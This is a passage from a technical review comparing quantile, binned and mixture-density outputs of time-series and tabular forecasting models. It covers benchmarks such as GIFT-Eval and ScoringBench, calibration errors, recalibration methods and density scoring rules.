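| M5 competition | 9 quantiles | 0.005 and 0.995 | Pinball loss |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub | 23 quantiles | 0.01 and 0.99 | WIS |
| GEFCom2014 | 99 quantiles | 0.01 and 0.99 | Pinball loss |
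| Metaculus | Full distribution | None within the question's range | Log score |

GIFT-Eval draws 97 forecasting tasks from 23 data sets. According to *$t_0$*, the benchmark doubles the pinball loss at each decile, adds it up over a data set, divides by the sum of the outcomes' absolute values, and reports the average of the nine results as the CRPS. Scoring every model on the same quantiles makes very different models comparable, so *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores forecasts of data not yet published, converts every model's output to fixed quantile levels. A model that produces a complete density gets no credit for what it predicts at other levels.

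Participants in the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014) forecast electricity load, prices, wind power and solar power. The organizers wanted to judge the whole distribution, so they asked for 99 quantiles, according to the announcement in R-bloggers' *Global energy forecasting competitions*. For a normally distributed outcome, the CRPS computed from those quantiles is within 1% of its true value, but none of them lies above the 99th percentile.

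The COVID-19 Forecast Hub needed a format that worked for small and large states, in quiet weeks and during surges. FluSight's bins required everyone to agree on a sensible range in advance, which Bracher and colleagues considered impractical in a new pandemic. Quantile values scale with the forecast, so the same 23 levels work for a forecast of 5 deaths or 5,000. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* lists all 23.

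Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, made the opposite choice and kept the log score. It says it wants to forecast consequential tail events and that log scores are more sensitive to them. It also considered scores that reward forecasts for being close to the outcome. Many users found it counterintuitive that log scores do not do this, but many also found distance-based scores unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks. A user survey was fairly evenly split.

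Metaculus had to limit that score, though. According to its *Scores FAQ*, it adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, on a scale where a flat forecast has density 1, so the penalty for an outcome within the question's range cannot exceed −log 0.01, or 4.6. An outcome outside the range is scored as a yes-or-no question, so the shape of the tail there has no effect. Metaculus calls the score proper, but the floor creates a small incentive to misreport, because a forecaster who believes the density at some value is well below 0.01 does best to report zero there. The site also stores a typical continuous forecast as 201 points of the CDF, so even this full distribution is a fine histogram.

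### Do quantile scores favor quantile models?

Several forecasting networks train on almost the same quantity that GIFT-Eval measures. *Zeus* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a model that minimizes the average pinball loss at the benchmark's nine levels, so its training loss differs from the test score only in how each series is scaled.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training directly on the deciles would give no advantage, since maximum likelihood would also find the correct deciles. Real models have limited capacity and data. A quantile network can use both to fit only the nine deciles being scored, while a density model's training loss also penalizes errors in the tails and in the fine shape of the density.

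Quantile scores also put models that forecast by drawing samples at a disadvantage, because estimating the τ-quantile from n draws raises the expected pinball loss by about τ(1 − τ)/(2nf), where f is the density at the quantile. For a perfect normal forecast with 100 draws, this adds about 0.9% to the decile score, which is larger than the gap of less than 0.1% between Aurora-X and TiRex-2 on GIFT-Eval.

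However, training a model on the score used to test it does not always give the best result on that score. When Landsgesell and colleagues trained TabPFN on the family of scores with power β, the version trained with β = 0.5 ranked among the best at every β they tested. They did not isolate the cause, but suggest that training length, model capacity and settings may all interact with the score. In the Irish household study, a flow trained by likelihood had lower pinball loss than quantile regression with 99 quantiles when the training set was small.

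Other experiments suggest that training a model on the score used to evaluate it helps. Moirai 2.0's CRPS improved when pinball loss replaced likelihood in training, and the CRPS of Lettner and colleagues' electricity-price flow improved when they trained it on the CRPS itself. Such training probably helps in many cases, but these results do not show how much of a quantile model's lead on a benchmark comes from it.

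The software package that returned its 0.9 quantile for every higher level lost nothing on GIFT-Eval's score. The M5 competition also used nine quantiles, but its highest level was 0.995. At that level, replacing a correct normal forecast's quantile with its 0.9 quantile would multiply the expected pinball loss by 3.7.

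## Calibration and accuracy in direct comparisons

A quantile model and a density model usually also differ in size, training data and network design, so a better score for one is weak evidence that its type of output is better. A cleaner test keeps the network and changes only the output head. Adler and colleagues ran such a test on five time-series foundation models: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong.

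### Different heads on the same networks

All five models came with quantile heads. Adler and colleagues ran a large and varied training set through each network, stored the internal representations, and trained new heads on them without changing the network. Each new head output either quantiles, a normal distribution, a Student's t-distribution, or a mixture of four distributions (normal, Student's t, log-normal and Laplace). The retrained quantile heads forecast as well as the originals.

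Each combination then forecast 64 steps ahead on six kinds of data, from hourly product reviews to monthly patent filings. The main measure was the calibration error, averaged over the nine deciles. It is 0 for perfect calibration and 0.5 if every outcome lies on the same side of all nine quantiles. A second measure compared the stated and actual coverage of the central 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals to show whether a forecast was too narrow or too wide.

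The quantile head, the Student's t head and the mixtures of five normals and of five Student's t-distributions had very similar calibration errors on every data set. The single normal head had a higher calibration error, and its intervals were consistently too wide. The accuracy of the median hardly differed between heads.

Adler and colleagues suspect that the normal distribution is too inflexible. The earlier example of a normal distribution fitted to outcomes from a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom shows how this could happen. The heavy tails raise the fitted standard deviation, so the fitted normal distribution is too wide in the middle.

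| Stated interval of the fitted normal | Outcomes inside it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24.3% |
| 40% | 47.2% |
| 60% | 67.3% |
| 80% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 94.7% |
| 98% | 97.0% |
| 99.8% | 99.0% |

At the nine deciles, this forecast has a calibration error of 0.025 and looks too cautious, even though its tails are too thin. Adler and colleagues checked no levels below 0.1 or above 0.9, and their separate test of the tails used only those two levels. If heavy tails explain their result, the normal heads that looked underconfident would have understated the risk of extreme outcomes.

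The experiment is also limited because all five networks had already been trained with pinball loss when the new heads were added. The results show that a Student's t or mixture head can produce calibrated forecasts from such a network, but not that training with that head from the start would work equally well. Datadog's trouble with its mixture arose when it trained with the mixture head from the start.

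### Calibration without pretraining

Adler and colleagues also tested two models without pretraining. ARIMA is a classical linear model that forecasts a normal distribution. N-BEATS is a neural network, which they trained on about 700 time steps per series. They trained it with both pinball loss and a normal likelihood, and pinball loss did better on every data set. The table gives the calibration errors for these models and for the five foundation models, which used their original quantile heads.

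| Data | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Crime reports | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Patent filings | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |
| Simulated normal noise | 0.004–0.012 | 0.072 | 0.122 |

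N-BEATS also forecast quantiles, but on most of the data its calibration error was at least twice that of the foundation models, so training with pinball loss is not enough to produce good calibration. Every model did poorly on the patent data, regardless of its output type.

On simulated normal noise, ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, even though its normal forecast distribution had exactly the right shape. The error must come from how the model was fitted or run, so ARIMA's poor results on the real data are weak evidence against normal forecasts.

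The glucose data show why a separate measure of calibration is useful. ARIMA had the lowest pinball loss, 56.3 against 56.6 for TiRex, but its calibration error was more than four times that of TiRex. Pinball loss also rewards sharpness, and Adler and colleagues found that it often tracked the accuracy of the median closely.

### Fourteen finished models

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) compares 14 whole models, not just their output heads, on 55 data set configurations from GIFT-Eval. Because the models also differ in network, size and training data, the study can show which ones to trust but can't explain the differences between them.

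The study computes the same calibration error at the same nine levels in three ways. Suppose a model forecasts a household's demand for one morning hour and one evening hour. Demand falls below the 0.1 quantile 5% of the time in the morning and 15% of the time in the evening. Pooling the two hours gives 10%, so the pooled error at this level is zero, although each hour is off by 5 percentage points. Now suppose the evening figure is the average of 5% on days when the predicted quantile is low and 25% on days when it is high. The error within these groups is 5 points in the first and 15 in the second, or 10 on average.

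The study calls the last measure quantile-conditioned. It is always at least as large as the per-step error, which is always at least as large as the pooled error, because misses in opposite directions cancel only if they are averaged before their absolute values are taken.

| Output | Models | Pooled | Per step | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture density | Five early versions of Moirai | 0.048–0.054 | 0.078–0.086 | 0.120–0.128 |
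| Quantiles | Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5, two sizes of Chronos-Bolt | 0.050–0.074 | 0.080–0.101 | 0.116–0.125 |
| Binned density | TabPFN-TS | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.120 |
| Bins, sampled step by step | Two sizes of Chronos-T5 | 0.102–0.104 | 0.124–0.125 | 0.149–0.152 |
| Samples from flow matching | Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

The mixtures and the quantile models overlap on all three measures. Moirai-Large, a mixture, has the lowest pooled and per-step errors, and TiRex, a quantile model, has the lowest conditioned error. The quantile models differ more from one another than the best of them differs from the best mixture. These Moirai versions predate the switch to quantiles, and their densities were not badly calibrated by current standards, regardless of how the switch affected accuracy.

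Chronos-T5 and Sundial did much worse. Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. Both models forecast by drawing sample paths. The study used 100 paths for each, and increasing the number to 500 changed the errors by at most 0.002. The Moirai models also drew 100 paths and were well calibrated, so sampling itself is not the cause.

TabPFN-TS uses bins and comes close to the quantile models, so bins alone don't explain the larger errors either. Chronos-Bolt, the successor to Chronos-T5, has about half its pooled error, but the improvement could come from either of two changes. Chronos-Bolt predicts quantiles instead of bins, and it forecasts 64 steps at once, whereas Chronos-T5 draws one value at a time and feeds it back as history. Sundial can represent almost any distribution but still produces forecasts that are far too narrow.

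### The tails of four models

An appendix to the study extends the test to the levels 0.01, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.99 for one model of each kind, using the 42 configurations with the most data. Models that draw samples use 500. The table gives the per-step error at each level.

| Level | Moirai-Base | Chronos-2 | Chronos-T5-Small | Sundial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.133 | 0.154 |
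| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.143 | 0.202 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.118 |
| 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.104 | 0.193 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.066 | 0.128 |

For the two better models, errors shrink toward the tails in absolute terms, as the study concludes, but an error of 0.010 at level 0.01 is as large as the probability being forecast. A model whose 1% quantile lay below every outcome would have the same error. For an insurer, an error of this size could mean that bad outcomes are twice as common as forecast, or that they hardly ever happen.

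The other two models clearly failed. Coverage of a 1% quantile can fall short by at most one percentage point, so errors of this size must come mainly from quantiles that are too high. On average, at least 12% of outcomes fell below Chronos-T5-Small's 1% quantile, and at least 14% fell below Sundial's.

Moirai-Base and Chronos-2 have nearly the same scores throughout the table, although Moirai-Base outputs a mixture density and Chronos-2 outputs quantiles. Chronos-2 was trained on quantile levels from 0.01 to 0.99. The appendix includes no model trained only on deciles, so it does not test how well software can extend a short grid of quantiles into the tails.

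### Errors that cancel

Pooling hid a good deal of miscalibration. The per-step error exceeded the pooled error for 98% of model and data set pairs, by 40% on average. In one extreme case, Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle had a pooled error of 0.008, which looks almost perfect, but at some hours the share of outcomes below a quantile was off by as much as 38 percentage points. The pooled error was small because misses in opposite directions at different times of day cancelled out.

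The conditioned measure also shows that Moirai-Small and Chronos-T5-Small made forecasts that were too extreme, with high forecasts too high and low ones too low. When Moirai-Small predicted high air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90% quantile.

The same pattern appeared in milder form elsewhere, including with TiRex on weekly electricity data and TabPFN-TS on hourly M4 competition data, so it occurred with mixtures, bins and quantiles. A complete density does not prevent it, because the whole distribution can be in the wrong place.

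Some of the conditioned error is noise. The study estimates how coverage changes with the predicted value by fitting an increasing curve, which shows some pattern even in random data. About half of TiRex's increase from per-step to conditioned error remained after a correction for this. Across all models, the increase was statistically significant for 65% of the pairs that the study could test.

A perfect forecast of solar power has a large calibration error at night. Every quantile and every outcome is then zero, so every outcome is at or below even the lowest quantile. Removing data sets in which one value is common barely changed the averages, but someone forecasting rainfall or intermittent sales would need a different check.

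### What recalibration repairs

If 20% of past outcomes fell below a model's 10% quantile, the simplest remedy is to relabel it as the 20% quantile. Recalibration does this at all levels with one increasing function g, so that the corrected quantile is

Q_new(τ) = Q(g(τ)).

Recalibration can improve a forecast's intervals without changing the network. For example, Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle contained only 77% of later outcomes. Recalibration replaced the 5% and 95% quantiles with the 2.1% and 97.5% quantiles, and coverage rose to 91%.

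The study fitted g on the earliest fifth of the forecasts for each series and tested it on the rest. For data sets with a single forecast per series, it set aside a fifth of the series instead. Four standard ways of estimating g gave similar results. With isotonic regression, the pooled error fell by 37%, the per-step error by 19% and the conditioned error by 15%.

Recalibration helped the models with the simplest faults most. It reduced pooled error by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, but by only 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. It also made some forecasts worse, and per-step error fell for only 62% of the pairs. When the fitting data were chosen at random instead of from the past, pooled error fell by 67%, which suggests that changes over time account for much of the shortfall.

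One function g cannot correct errors that differ between time steps. In the household example, 5% of morning outcomes and 15% of evening outcomes fell below the 0.1 quantile. Lowering both quantiles would improve calibration in the evening and worsen it in the morning. The study proves that the per-step error after any such relabeling is at least half the original difference between the per-step and pooled errors. Correcting each hour separately would remove this limit, but it requires enough data for each hour.

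The grid of quantile levels also limits recalibration. Chronos-2 could supply quantiles near levels 0.021 and 0.975 because its requested levels ran from 0.01 to 0.99. If the model had produced only deciles, the forecaster would have had to assume a shape for the tails. A forecaster who has checked coverage only at the deciles must also make an assumption about g at other levels.

The next table compares two ways of fitting g. Isotonic regression follows the observed coverage and stays constant beyond the last level used in the fit. Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of g(τ) are a linear function of the log-odds of τ, so two fitted parameters determine g at every level. The errors are averages over the four models from the tail test.

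| Level | No recalibration | Isotonic, fitted on 13 levels | Isotonic, fitted on deciles | Platt, fitted on deciles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.019 | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| 0.95 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.017 | 0.106 | 0.027 |

At the outermost levels, isotonic regression fitted on deciles was worse than no recalibration. Platt scaling roughly halved the error with the same information because it assumes a shape for g. Checking the tail levels directly worked even better.

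### Bins against 999 quantiles

Tabular models allow a closer comparison between a binned density and a fine quantile grid. TabPFN-3 outputs bins, while TabICLv2 outputs 999 quantiles. The two networks have much in common, because TabPFN-3 uses TabICLv2's way of grouping columns and compressing each row, but they are trained differently.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports the pinball loss at the deciles on regression data from TabArena, a public benchmark for tabular models. TabPFN-3, which predicts probabilities over bins, came first, ahead of TabICLv2, boosted trees trained for quantiles, quantile random forests and linear quantile regression. It did so even though pinball loss is the usual training loss for quantile models.

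The result needs some caution because Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, ran the test itself. The score of nearly 1.00 is also normalized so that the best model on a test split gets 1 and the worst gets 0. TabPFN-3 therefore won almost everywhere, but its margins could have been tiny. Prior Labs credits the binned head with producing better-calibrated distributions than dedicated quantile methods, but pinball loss does not measure calibration separately, and nobody tested the two networks with their heads swapped.

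*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a larger comparison from outside the company, tested 51 models and variants on 101 regression data sets, with at most 2,400 training rows each. It ranked the models by CRPS on each data set and averaged the ranks.

| Model | Output | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Tabular | Quantiles | 8.7 |
| TabPFN-3 | Bins | 8.7 |
| TabICLv2 | 999 quantiles | about 14.1 |
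| TabPFN-2.5 | Bins | 18.2 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Bins | 22.9 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | Quantiles | 36.6 |
| NGBoost, boosted trees | Normal distribution | 39.8 |

A quantile model and a binned model tie for first place, and other models of both types rank lower. The large gap in the table is between pretrained networks and boosted trees. The cap on training rows may have favored the pretrained networks, which need less task-specific data.

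TabICLv2 trails TabPFN-3 by about five ranks, but this overstates the difference because most of the entries between them are fine-tuned copies of TabPFN-2.5. The gap is also not statistically significant: with 51 entries and 101 data sets, the benchmark's test requires a difference of about eight ranks. However, the test is strict because it accounts for comparisons between all pairs of models, so this result does not show that the two models are equal.

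Landsgesell and colleagues wrapped TabICLv2 in a conformal calibration method, which uses past errors to build a distribution with the right coverage on average, and its mean rank worsened to about 32. They explain that the wrapper damaged a distribution that was already good because the model had been trained on an approximate CRPS.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) adds a newer model to the same benchmark. TabPFN-3.5 reached a mean rank of 2.9, compared with 7.6 for TabPFN-3 among the same competitors, and had a better CRPS than TabPFN-3 on 85 of the 101 data sets. The company ran its own model but used the benchmark's code and the published results for the competitors. Rerunning TabPFN-3 reproduced its published CRPS to within a tenth of a percent.

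Both TabPFN versions output binned densities, so the form of output cannot explain this gain. The new network has 220 million parameters instead of 58 million, encodes the inputs in new ways, and was trained on different synthetic data. The median improvement in CRPS was only 1.3%, so a jump of almost five ranks can reflect a small difference in accuracy.

The order changes when the same model forecasts time series. On fev-bench, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, TabPFN-3.5 came sixth on a quantile score. The five entries ahead of it (TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0) all output quantiles. But they were also built for time series, while TabPFN-3.5 had no training specific to time series, so this ranking is no better evidence for quantiles than ScoringBench is for bins.

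### The same bins with different training scores

In one part of ScoringBench, Landsgesell and colleagues varied only the scoring rule, fine-tuning TabPFN-2.5 under many rules while keeping the same network and binned output. The mean ranks on CRPS were as follows.

| Fine-tuned on | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| Continuous ranked logarithmic score | 11.1 |
| CRPS | about 12.7 |
| No fine-tuning | 18.2 |
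| Cross-entropy of the bins | 18.4 |
| 90% interval score | 19.7 |

Like the CRPS, the continuous ranked logarithmic score evaluates a yes-or-no forecast at every threshold, but it uses a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one. For fixed bins, training on cross-entropy is equivalent to training on the log score. Fine-tuning on the log score left the rank almost unchanged, while fine-tuning on a score for the whole CDF improved the rank by five to seven places. The differences in the scores themselves were negligible by the benchmark's classification.

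The 90% interval score uses only the quantiles at levels 0.05 and 0.95. A model can improve its score without improving the quantiles between them, which may be why that version ranked below the original on CRPS.

Moirai's switch from a mixture density to nine quantiles changed both the model's head and its training score. In ScoringBench, changing only the score improved a density model's CRPS. Training Moirai's mixture on the CRPS may therefore have delivered some of the same gain while keeping the density.

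### Scoring the densities themselves

CRPS does not reveal much about the fine shape of a density, so ScoringBench also includes scores that use the density directly. One of them is the quadratic score,

∫ f(x)² dx − 2f(y),

where lower is better. It stays finite even when the forecast density at the outcome is zero. For a household peak of 3 kW, the forecast with density y/8 scores 1/3 − 0.75, or −0.42, and the uniform forecast from 0 to 4 kW scores −0.25.

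The first term causes trouble for a fine quantile grid. If two neighbouring quantiles are a distance w apart and hold probability p between them, the density in the gap is p/w and the gap contributes

(p/w)² · w = p²/w

to the integral. On a grid of 999 levels, p is 0.001. Two quantiles that happen to lie a millionth of a kilowatt apart would add 1 to the score on every day, whatever the outcome. This is three times the size of the correct forecast's expected score, −0.33. The pinball loss would hardly change. Bins with fixed borders avoid the problem.

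Landsgesell and colleagues therefore smooth the quantile forecasts before computing any density score. They draw an increasing curve through the CDF, divide the range of outcomes into bins of equal width, and compute the probability of each bin. TabPFN already outputs a histogram, so it does not need this conversion. A density score for TabICLv2 depends on the benchmark's smoothing as well as on the network, and a different bin width could change the score even if the 999 quantiles stayed the same.
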